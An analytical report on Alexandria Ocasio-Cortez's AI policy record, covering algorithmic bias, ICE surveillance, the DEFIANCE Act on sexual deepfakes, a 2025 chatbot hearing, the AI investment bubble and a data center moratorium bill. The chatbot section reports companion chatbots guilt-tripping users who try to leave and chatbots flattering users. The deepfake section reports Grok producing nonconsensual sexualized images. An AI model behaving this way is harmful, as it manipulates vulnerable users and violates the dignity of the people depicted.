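# Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on AI regulation: present harms, corporate power and labor

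## Bias, surveillance and sexual deepfakes: harms to individuals

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, known as AOC, is a Democrat who has served in the US House of Representatives since January 2019. She represents New York's 14th district, which covers parts of the Bronx and Queens. Since 2025 she has sat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles telecommunications, consumer protection, energy and health, among other areas. Its remit therefore covers much of what Congress might do about artificial intelligence (AI).

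Republicans hold the majority in the House that sits until January 2027. As a member of the minority, Ocasio-Cortez can introduce bills, question witnesses, offer amendments and look for Republican partners, but the majority decides which bills get a committee vote and which reach the floor. A discharge petition, the main way around the leadership, needs 218 signatures. Her record on AI therefore consists mostly of questions, speeches and bills that have not become law.

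Most of that record concerns present harms, meaning damage that AI systems or the AI industry already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. AI safety advocates are researchers and campaigners who give first priority to existential risk, the risk that very capable AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A legislator can want to address both, but they lead to different kinds of law. Someone whom AI has already injured can show a court what happened, and legislators can write a remedy for that injury. Rules against existential risk have to work in advance, by requiring tests or limiting development, because nobody can sue over extinction. Marx (2026), in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, an essay for The Nation, credits her with listening to "victims who have felt those harms firsthand", though this is a commentator's reading rather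 than her own account of her priorities.

### Automated bias

Ocasio-Cortez raised algorithmic bias within weeks of arriving in Congress. At an event honoring Martin Luther King in January 2019, she said that facial recognition and other algorithms "always have these racial inequities that get translated", because the people who make them build in their own assumptions. "If you don't fix the bias, then you're just automating the bias," she concluded, as quoted by Live Science. Critics mocked her, arguing that algorithms are mathematical and mathematics has no prejudices. A computer scientist writing for Columbia Engineering responded that she was "basically right".

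A program can be trained without any mathematical error and still produce unequal results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers train a program to tell men from women in photographs, with two possible rules. Rule A misclassifies 2% of lighter-skinned faces and 30% of darker-skinned faces, while Rule B misclassifies 6% of each. Training selects whichever rule makes fewer total mistakes on the example photographs.

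| | 900 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned faces | 500 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes under rule A | 18 + 30 = 48 | 10 + 150 = 160 |
| Mistakes under rule B | 54 + 6 = 60 | 30 + 30 = 60 |

With the lopsided collection, the program adopts rule A. Its makers can truthfully advertise that it is right more than 95% of the time, even though its error rate for darker-skinned people is fifteen times that for everyone else. With the balanced collection, the program adopts rule B. Nobody intended the disparity, and the only difference between the two cases is whose pictures the engineers gathered.

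Later that January, Ocasio-Cortez shared a study of Amazon's facial analysis software by researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto. GeekWire (2019) reported that the software mistook women for men 19% of the time and darker-skinned women for men 31% of the time. Matt Wood, Amazon's general manager of AI, disputed the findings. The study tested how well the software guessed gender, whereas police use facial recognition to match a face to a name, and a program could do badly at one task and well at the other.

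She pressed the point on May 22, 2019, at a House Oversight Committee hearing on facial recognition, where she questioned Joy Buolamwini, founder of the advocacy group Algorithmic Justice League. Ocasio-Cortez asked whether the algorithms worked best on women, and Buolamwini said no. Asked the same about people of color, she answered "Absolutely not," HuffPost reported. The questions led up to Ocasio-Cortez's claim that the technology can worsen existing racial bias in criminal justice. In written testimony to another House committee a month later, Buolamwini (2019) cited *Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit of commercial gender classifiers that she wrote with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The classifiers' error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

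A much larger test, which did cover identification, followed that December. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, ran 189 facial recognition algorithms and found that many of them wrongly matched two different Asian or African American people 10 to 100 times as often as two different white people. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which fits the explanation from training data. The fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate. These results are seven years old and are little evidence about the products on sale today, but they show that this kind of bias was common and that engineers could reduce it. Her "always" was therefore too strong, but her condition ("if you don't fix the bias") was right.

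New's *Being Progressive Shouldn't Mean Being Anti-Algorithm* conceded that her comments were correct but objected to the framing, worrying that progressives would turn against algorithms in general. The objection has some merit, because an auditor can count a program's mistakes group by group, as in the table above, but can seldom do the same for a police officer or a judge.

### Surveillance and ICE

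Reducing facial recognition's error rates would not have satisfied Ocasio-Cortez, because greater accuracy also makes the technology more effective for surveillance. The official record of the May hearing, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), includes an October 2018 Washington Post article that she submitted. The article reported that Amazon had met officials from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, about a system that could identify immigrants by their faces. Speaking to reporters after the hearing, she linked the technology's spread to "a global rise in authoritarianism and fascism", BuzzFeed News reported in *AOC*. IAPP (2019), the privacy professionals' association, described her as intent on legislation.

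Seven years later, she made the accusation directly. "We have seen ICE partner with AI companies to surveil Americans," she said on June 24, 2026, in her office's release, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would halt data center construction until Congress passes AI safeguards. The release does not name any of the companies or cite a contract.

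Other sources provide evidence of the partnership. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir, a data analysis company, about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. ICE has also bought services from Clearview AI, which compares a face with billions of photographs copied from the web. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that ICE agents were using a facial recognition app on their phones to identify people.

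Whether this amounts to surveilling Americans depends on what "surveilling" means. Clearview collects its images from the open web, so they inevitably include citizens, and an agent who points a phone at a stranger cannot know the stranger's nationality beforehand. Both facts support Ocasio-Cortez. But she offered no evidence about whom ICE searches for and how often, which would be needed to show that the agency uses these tools to watch citizens as a matter of policy.

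### What the DEFIANCE Act would do

Ocasio-Cortez's most developed proposal on AI deals with sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual images or videos of real people, made or altered with AI and created or shared without their consent. In an April 2024 Rolling Stone interview, she described coming across a sexual deepfake of herself. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) quotes her recalling that she thought, "I need to get this off my screen." She spoke of the shock of seeing an image that others might believe, and TurnTo23 quoted her as saying that some images "don't leave a person". At a press conference on January 22, 2026, Ocasio-Cortez, who is also a survivor of sexual assault, argued that people make deepfakes with the same intention as rapists, which she described as "power, domination, and humiliation".

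In remarks that her office published as *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez said that over 90% of all AI deepfake images are nonconsensual pornography. The nearest figure that the bill's Senate sponsors give is 96%, but it comes from a 2019 study of deepfake *videos*, done years before image generators reached the general public. She also said that one in eight teenagers knows a friend who has been a target, and then that an American middle or high school student "most likely" knows a victim. One in eight is a great many children, but it does not support "most likely."

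The Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act, or DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue over forged intimate images, extending a right that federal law has provided since 2022 for the disclosure of real ones. The following account is based on the text the Senate passed in January 2026, the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*.

The person in the picture may sue if others can identify her by her face, a birthmark or a name displayed alongside. A guardian may sue for a child. The picture must be intimate, software must have created or altered it, and a reasonable person must be unable to tell it from a real one. Labeling the picture "fake" is no defense.

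Four kinds of conduct expose a defendant to a suit:

- knowingly making the forgery, or possessing it, with intent to disclose it;
- knowingly disclosing it;
- knowingly soliciting and receiving it;
- knowingly making it with no plan to show anyone, if the maker knew or recklessly ignored that this harmed the victim or was likely to.

In every case the victim must also prove that she did not consent and that the defendant knew this or recklessly disregarded it. (There must be a link to interstate commerce as well, which use of the internet normally supplies.)

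Suppose a boy runs a classmate's photograph through an app that removes her clothes, then sends the result to two friends, one of whom had asked for it. Her parents could sue the boy and the friend who asked. The other friend would be liable only if he passed the picture on or kept it intending to do so.

A victim who wins can choose a fixed $150,000 without proving her losses, or $250,000 if the conduct is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She can instead claim her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. The court can also award punitive damages and order the defendant to pay her legal fees and delete the picture. She may ask to sue under a pseudonym, and has ten years to sue from the date she discovers the violation or turns 18, whichever is later.

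These are strong remedies against a defendant whom the victim can find and who has money, but many defendants are anonymous and have no savings. Senators acknowledged the problem of anonymity in the bill's findings, which state that victims "may not be able to determine who has created the content". A plaintiff can already sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a website to hand over account records, but that costs money, and the records may lead to a disposable account or a foreign country. The bill adds no new way to identify defendants. Its long time limit does help, since a victim can still sue a culprit who is identified years later.

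A $150,000 judgment against a penniless sixteen-year-old would be mostly uncollectable, as would an award of legal fees. That leaves the deletion order and any deterrent effect from the threat of a ruinous debt. Nobody can measure that effect before the bill becomes law.

### Toolmakers and the Grok images

At the January press conference, Ocasio-Cortez complained that "corporations are finding new ways to profit from the creation of these deepfakes," but her bill does rather little about corporations. Laurel Lee, the Florida Republican who leads the bill with her in the House, explained that it allows suits against the individual who makes or spreads the image, not the technology company that carries it, and leaves the companies' existing liability protections in place (Norwood News, 2026). The main protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from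 most suits over what their users post.

Events in the preceding weeks had shown why the distinction matters. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days. One company supplied the tool, made the images and ran the site that displayed them. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on January 13, 2026, while, as The Washington Times (2026) noted, Grok was drawing a great deal of attention. The Senate had already passed a version in 2024, so the scandal explains at most the timing of the 2026 vote.

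A Grok user who typed such a request would closely fit the bill's language, having solicited and received the forgery. The company's liability is less clear. The bill allows suits against "any person", which in federal law ordinarily includes companies, but a plaintiff would have to show that the company *knowingly* produced a forgery of her and at least recklessly ignored her lack of consent. Judges would have to decide whether it is enough that the company knew, in general, what people were using its product for. They would also have to decide whether Section 230, a law about users' posts, covers a picture that the company's own model generated.

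AI companies do not seem alarmed by the bill. Microsoft supports it, and OpenAI endorsed it in 2026. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called it "smart legislation" in a statement that the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act*. These endorsements suggest, though only indirectly, that the industry expects the lawsuits to target its customers.

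Some supporters favor the bill's focus on people who make and spread deepfakes rather than on platforms. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks positions on the bill, cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, for the view that this approach avoids discouraging lawful speech. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, endorsed the 2024 version on similar grounds. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, took the opposite view in June 2024, warning that platforms making honest efforts to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. Section 230 addresses much of her concern about material that users upload, but it may not protect companies that generate images themselves.

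The free speech objection has more force against the rule on labels. The bill covers a photorealistic sexual image of a politician even if it is plainly marked as satire, though it excludes cartoons and crude montages because nobody would take them for real. The bill keeps the 2022 law's exception for matters of public concern. The satirist could argue that it applies, but he might have to do so in court at his own expense. The argument for ignoring labels is that an image can humiliate someone even if nobody is fooled. Both points seem right, and a judge would have to decide where to draw the line.

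### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress had already passed a different law on deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including forgeries, a crime punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The act's definition of a forgery is close to the one in the DEFIANCE Act. Ocasio-Cortez describes how the two differ: "TAKE IT DOWN gave us removal, and DEFIANCE will give us recourse and restitution."

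The Take It Down Act and the DEFIANCE Act address different problems, so neither makes the other redundant. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove images even when nobody knows who made them, which is when a lawsuit is weakest. But the 48-hour deadline gives platforms an incentive to delete images before checking whether they are lawful. The act's criminal penalties also depend on a prosecutor taking the case and proving it beyond reasonable doubt. Under the DEFIANCE Act, the victim decides whether to sue and receives any money awarded. She can also sue someone who made or requested a forgery but never published it.

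The earlier law undercuts one of her claims. In the June 2026 release, she attributed ICE surveillance, rising electricity bills and the harm from deepfakes to "the absence of federal legislation to regulate AI". A federal act on sexual deepfakes had by then been law for a year.

### Progress in Congress

Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, lead the bill in the Senate. According to CongressDocket's *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024), senators introduced the first version on January 30, 2024 and passed it, with changes, on July 23. Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a House version that March. The House never voted, and both bills lapsed when that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced the legislation on May 21, 2025. The Hill's *Ocasio-Cortez reintroduces bill to empower AI deepfake victims* (2025) reported that Lee was now its co-leader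 in the House. The Senate passed the bill again in January 2026.

Both times, the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, which means there was no roll call and any one senator could have stopped it by objecting. That is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than a vote of 100 to 0, but no senator objected, and nearly 60 House members from both parties have sponsored or cosponsored the bill.

The House has not voted on the bill. In July 2026 Politico reported, citing four people who work closely on it, that Republican leaders were holding it back to avoid giving Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible run for president in 2028. She agrees, and told an interviewer on July 30 that political bias against her was keeping bipartisan bills from passing and that Congress should not let abusers go free "because you just don't like a girl" (DeFrank, 2026, *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators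 Is Frozen in Congress*). Lee said she had "growing concern" about the delay.

Politico's sources are anonymous and want the bill to pass, so they have an interest in embarrassing the people who are blocking it. Their account of the 2028 race also does not by itself explain why the House let the 2024 version lapse without a vote. But Republican leaders have not objected to the bill's substance. Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called it "very important" and gave no timetable. Wheeler's *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don't Want To Pass It* reports that Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters he supported it but was unsure where it stood in committee. Because these leaders praise the bill but will not schedule it, a political motive is a reasonable guess, though nobody has proved one.

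Ocasio-Cortez has told people to "ask Jim Jordan", but his committee has received only one of the two bills. Her bill has been there since the day she introduced it, according to WTFVote's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025). The bill the Senate passed is at the House desk, and Johnson can bring it to the floor without Jordan's help.

The media personality Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on November 17, 2026, to ask for a House vote on the bill (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). The House had not voted by December 2, according to Semblen. If it does not act before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse for a second time and its sponsors will have to start again in both chambers.

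## The November 2025 chatbot hearing: profit motives, the AI bubble and industry money

The DEFIANCE Act would mostly reach individuals who misuse AI. On November 18, 2025, at a House subcommittee hearing on chatbots, Ocasio-Cortez turned to the companies and their finances. Three experts testified: the psychiatrists Marlynn Wei and John Torous, and Jennifer King, who studies data privacy at Stanford. Most members spent their five minutes on users' safety and privacy. Ocasio-Cortez wanted to tell "an economic story about AI, in addition to a psychological story". The transcript, Rev's *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*, shows an argument in six steps:

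1. AI companies have attracted huge investments without yet making a profit, so they are under pressure to find revenue.
2. That pressure leads them to encourage emotional dependence and to mine users' intimate conversations.
3. Distressed users get hurt, sometimes fatally.
4. US economic growth and stock market gains now rest on a handful of these companies.
5. This is an AI bubble, meaning that investment far exceeds what earnings can justify, and a crash could threaten the economy as in 2008.
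6. The public should not pay to rescue the companies.

Harm to chatbot users and the bursting of an AI bubble could each happen without the other, so claims about them need separate evidence.

### Profit pressure and private conversations

Ocasio-Cortez said the AI sector "has not turned a profit". That was too sweeping, because the four companies she had named (Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta) were all making large profits, mostly from advertising, software, retail and cloud computing. But it was true of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was losing money. Quartz reported at the time that OpenAI was valued at $500 billion and had signed $1.1 trillion in agreements with chip and cloud companies. OpenAI would need far more revenue to meet those obligations.

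Ocasio-Cortez questioned King, who agreed that companies had changed their privacy policies as they introduced AI products and that their business model contributed to the changes. King also confirmed that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, does not cover what people tell chatbots. The law applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and a chatbot company is normally none of these. But Ocasio-Cortez did not ask whether financial pressure makes chatbots more dangerous, and King did not say that it does.

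The companies' decisions are better evidence. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose their advertisements, with exceptions for sensitive subjects such as health. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, while promising not to sell conversations to advertisers or show advertisements next to conversations about mental health. Both companies were turning conversations into revenue, as she had said they would. Both also exempted some of the "deepest fears" she said they could mine, although they set those exemptions themselves and can drop them.

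Advertising gives a company a reason to want users' conversations. It can also lead to harm, because a company that earns more when people keep talking has a reason to make its chatbot hard to leave. Researchers at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells from users of companion apps, which offer simulated friends or partners. In five of the six apps, as Wei told the subcommittee, the chatbot sometimes responded to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty or applying emotional pressure. The sixth app's chatbot did not, so the tactic is a choice rather than a by-product of the technology.

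But every reply uses computing power, so a company can lose money on a long conversation with someone on a free plan. King recalled that many users objected when OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering, so users' tastes, as well as investors' demands, push companies toward flattery. Torous offered a simpler explanation, that making chatbots safer is expensive and companies have little incentive to do it. On that view, a company short of money could harm lonely people by spending too little on protecting them, even if it never set out to exploit them.

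### Evidence of psychological harm

The worst cases raised at the hearing, including the suicides of two teenage boys after long conversations with chatbots, show that serious harm is possible but not how often it happens. Torous cited OpenAI's estimate that more than a million users a week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicide planning. Many of those users would have been suicidal anyway, so the figure measures distress among ChatGPT's users, not harm caused by the chatbot. It also shows how many people depend on the chatbot responding well.

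Wei said that in one study, chatbots responded appropriately to messages showing suicidal thoughts or delusions in roughly 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 93% for human clinicians and about half for chatbots marketed for therapy. In a test of mental health emergencies among teenagers, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately 83% of the time and companion apps only 22%. These studies graded replies and did not follow what happened to real users, and the models they tested are more than a year old.

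A randomized trial published in March 2025 by researchers at MIT and OpenAI comes closer to measuring effects on people. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people a text or voice version of ChatGPT and a type of conversation for four weeks. People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse. The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

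Chatbots designed for treatment have done better. Wei described a trial in which a therapy chatbot trained by clinicians reduced depression by about 50% and anxiety by about 30% over eight weeks. The chatbot was Dartmouth College's Therabot, and the trial had 210 participants. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of getting any attention at all. In another study, of women in a war zone, a chatbot reduced anxiety by 30% and human therapists by 50%.

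The evidence therefore supports her claim that chatbots endanger some distressed users, but nobody has established how many, or whether the harm outweighs the help others receive. Wei answered "Unfortunately, we don't know" when asked about the long-term effects on adolescents.

### Is there an AI bubble?

Ocasio-Cortez muddled her figures on the economy. She attributed all US economic growth to seven companies, then "at least" 40% of it, and finally 40% of *stock* growth, although she had already said AI companies accounted for 80% of the year's stock gains. She seems to have meant the figures that the investor Ruchir Sharma had published in the Financial Times that October, which were 40% of economic growth and 80% of stock gains.

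Even the 40% figure depends on how economists count imports. Data centers contain many imported chips, which do not add to gross domestic product. If a company spends $100 on a data center and $60 of that goes to foreign manufacturers, US output rises by only $40. Her broader point, that growth depended heavily on a few companies' spending, still holds after accounting for imports.

The spending has grown since. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole year. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in twelve months.

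They are borrowing to make up the difference. The Bank of England expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice last year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) puts the total these companies could have to pay at just over $4 trillion, including leases, guarantees and promised purchases as well as debt.

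Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, compared that spending with revenue in an April speech, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event* (2026). She said the industry took in $20 billion in 2025 and would need roughly $2 trillion a year by 2030. Revenue would have to multiply by about 2.5 every year for five years. Her starting figure looks low, since OpenAI alone expected to end 2025 with annualized sales above $20 billion. With a higher starting figure, the required growth would be slower but still extraordinary.

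Those who deny there is a bubble point to demand. Amazon's cloud division says it has sold its capacity into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). Amazon expects the division to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Companies with customers waiting are in a very different position from the many dot-com firms that had hardly any customers in 1999. But some of the biggest customers are AI companies that pay with investors' money, which sometimes comes from their own suppliers, so part of the demand will disappear if the investors pull back.

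A bubble can form around a useful technology. Google says its servers have a useful life of six years. In a hypothetical case, a company buys $60 billion of servers and earns $4 billion a year from them for three years, then $12 billion a year for three more as more customers use the service. It earns $48 billion in total, $12 billion less than it spent, even though the service worked throughout and its annual earnings tripled. Its investors were right that AI was useful but wrong about how soon earnings would grow. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the dot-com peak, while online shopping kept growing.

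Warren calls AI a bubble but also says it has "enormous potential". Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, similarly credits AI investment with helping Britain's economy while warning of trouble if profits come late (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez's phrase "empty promise" blurs the distinction between whether AI companies are overpriced and whether the technology has potential. This matters because she used the bubble argument against warnings of AI doom in September 2026, and overpriced shares are evidence about investors' judgment but little evidence of what AI systems can do.

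Whether a crash would resemble 2008 depends on who bears the losses. When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, shareholders bore most of them, and the recession that followed was mild. In 2008 the losses hit heavily indebted banks, which cut their lending, and people with no connection to the housing market lost their jobs. At the time of the hearing, the largest companies could still pay for most of their building with their own cash, so the dot-com crash was the closer comparison. A year of borrowing has made Ocasio-Cortez's warning more plausible. Warren says banks now lend both to AI companies and to the private funds that finance them, and the Bank of England says these links make stress more likely to spread.

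### Who opposes a bailout

"We should not entertain a bailout of these corporations," Ocasio-Cortez told the subcommittee, at a time when the government was denying people health care and food assistance. It was the only specific recommendation she made to Congress that day, and it concerned the AI bubble rather than chatbot safety.

The White House had already taken the same position. Earlier that month OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had endorsed a federal "backstop" for the company's borrowing, but backed away from the idea within a day. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not need or seek one. Sacks's reasoning applies when one company fails, but Ocasio-Cortez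 was describing a crash that hit all of them at once, when there might be no healthy rival to take over.

Some critics think the help has already begun. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that government contracts and looser rules protect AI companies if private investors withdraw, Common Dreams reported. Calling this a "bailout" is a stretch, since an agency may buy software because it needs it. But a politician can sincerely rule out an emergency rescue and still support the companies in other ways.

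On October 29, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, both progressive Democrats, introduced a resolution declaring that failing AI companies should go through bankruptcy and that federal help should go to workers, retirees and poorer communities. *‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026) lists 13 original sponsors, and Ocasio-Cortez is not among them. But members often add their names later, and the resolution closely follows what she had said a year earlier, so her absence is no sign that she disagrees. The Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) lists the Future of Life Institute, best known for warning about existential risk, among the endorsers. Some AI safety advocates and her allies therefore agree, at least on bailouts.

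Such a resolution has no legal force, and this one will lapse in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Casar wants an early vote in the new House. Even if it passes, the Federal Reserve can still make emergency loans with the Treasury secretary's approval and without asking Congress. The law already forbids using that power to save a single failing company, but not to support a whole market. To make the promise binding, Congress would have to narrow the power. Doing so could hurt sound businesses and their workers, because the same loans can keep those businesses open in a panic.

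### AI money in elections

Ocasio-Cortez mentioned the level of AI lobbying in Congress at the hearing, just before she rejected a bailout. On March 26, 2026, she wrote in a post that Fox News (2026) quoted, "Politicians — especially Dems — should pledge not to take AI money." She argued that AI companies were buying influence before the midterm elections, and that Democrats who accepted their money would lose "authority and trust" as the public bore the cost.

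Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta had committed about $65 million to political groups of its own. Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Spending against a candidate like Bores can discourage other legislators from writing similar bills, even if he wins.

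A pledge would do little about that. These groups, known as super PACs, may spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them, so a candidate has nothing to refuse. A pledge could cover donations from company committees and executives, which the law caps. Ocasio-Cortez did not say whether "AI money" also included donations from ordinary employees. Her campaign raised $4.4 million in the third quarter of 2025, all from individuals, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Ocasio-Cortez Addresses Economic Risks Associated with AI Bubble* (2025).

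Some of the money comes from supporters of regulation. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The pledge could weaken the laws she wants if Democrats who favor regulation refused such help while their opponents kept theirs. Her side can answer that Anthropic also sells AI and has an interest in rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors can. That answer is weaker against private donors who fear an AI catastrophe and own no stake in the industry, because they have no product to protect, though they may have too much influence for other reasons.

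### Federal preemption of state laws

Much of this money is meant to influence whether Congress will override, or "preempt", state laws on AI. Three Democrats on the panel, Frank Pallone, Lori Trahan and Lizzie Fletcher, attacked a Republican plan at the chatbot hearing that would bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The House had passed the plan in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. Trahan said Republicans were now trying to put a ban into the annual defense bill.

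Ocasio-Cortez did not mention preemption in her five minutes. Her earlier vote against the budget bill is weak evidence of her position on it, because every other Democrat who voted also opposed the bill, which also cut taxes and Medicaid. In July 2026, she answered criticism of New York State's moratorium on data centers in a committee session that her office published as *If Anyone Wants to Live Right Next to One* (2026). Defending one state's policy suggests some sympathy for state regulation, but it does not show which state laws, if any, she would let a federal standard replace.

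## The Data Center Moratorium Act: jobs, communities and conditions on growth

Unlike New York's moratorium, the federal bill that Ocasio-Cortez sponsors with Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, would apply nationwide. It would stop work on data centers, the large buildings of computers where companies train and run AI models. The two sponsors announced the bill on March 25, 2026, and Sanders introduced the Senate version the same day. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats.

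### What the bill would stop

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), building or upgrading an AI data center "may not commence or proceed" once the bill becomes law. The word "proceed" means crews would have to stop work on half-finished sites. Existing data centers could keep running. The bill does not define "upgrading", but it counts server racks as part of a data center, so installing newer chips in an existing one might also be illegal.

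A site counts as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests:

- its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its size;
- it can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average use of 16,000 American homes, and its equipment can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool the hardware with liquid.

The bill never defines "at scale", so the courts or a federal agency would have to. The power test is precise but would cover some sites that have nothing to do with AI, such as a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting.

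The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws meeting three conditions:

1. The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective.
2. Workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth.
3. New data centers do not raise household bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They get no subsidies and create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

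The new legislation would also have to end the moratorium expressly. In practice, this is the only requirement with legal force. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later one could end the halt with a one-sentence law that ignored all three conditions. Ocasio-Cortez's office calls the prohibition "temporary", but the bill has no expiry date, so the halt would continue indefinitely if Congress did nothing. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, by contrast, recommends a "time-bound" halt.

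The conditions are very demanding if read literally. "Artificial intelligence products" could include a spam filter, and any data center that draws some of its power from a gas plant makes climate change slightly worse. Congress would have to write the definitions and thresholds that the bill lacks.

The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, covering its financing, water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages, and temporary and permanent jobs. It could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, though the bill sets no fines.

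The bill also bans exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers, or for large-scale AI work, to any country without comparable laws. No country, including the United States, has laws that meet all three conditions, so the ban would initially cover nearly the whole world, including close allies.

### The two texts on safety

Summaries of the bill give the impression that Ocasio-Cortez removed a reference to humanity's future from the House version. She did not. The House text on her website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has the same safety clause as the Senate's, word for word. LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026), a page that tracks the House bill, lists the two as the same. The wording differs only between her June release and the March announcement, Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI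 Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Each of the four documents lists what unsafe AI products might threaten, starting with working families' health, privacy and civil rights. The last item is as follows:

| Document | Last item on the list |
|---|---|
| Senate bill, March 25 | "the future of humanity" |
| Sanders's announcement, March 25 | "the future of humanity" |
| House bill, text dated June 4 | "the future of humanity" |
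| Ocasio-Cortez's release, June 24 | "long-term economic and social stability" |

She gives no reason in her release for the different wording, which has no legal effect. The wording is poor evidence that she wanted to avoid the subject, since she speaks of the "existential harm" AI poses in the same release. Both bills quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out".

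### Pollution, water and power bills

On July 21, at an Energy and Commerce Committee session, Ocasio-Cortez asked her colleagues to raise a hand if they wanted to live next to a data center. She had just visited Memphis, where Elon Musk's xAI has a very large one. She described methane turbines, coal ash and wastewater facilities within one block, and said that "everyone in that area is getting poisoned", according to remarks published by her office (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

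There is good evidence about the turbines, which xAI brought in to generate its own electricity. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the project, counted 35 of them in aerial images, when xAI had no air permit for any. The county permitted 15 that July. Using satellite data, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs, had risen 79% immediately around the site. City tests in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, which did not include ozone.

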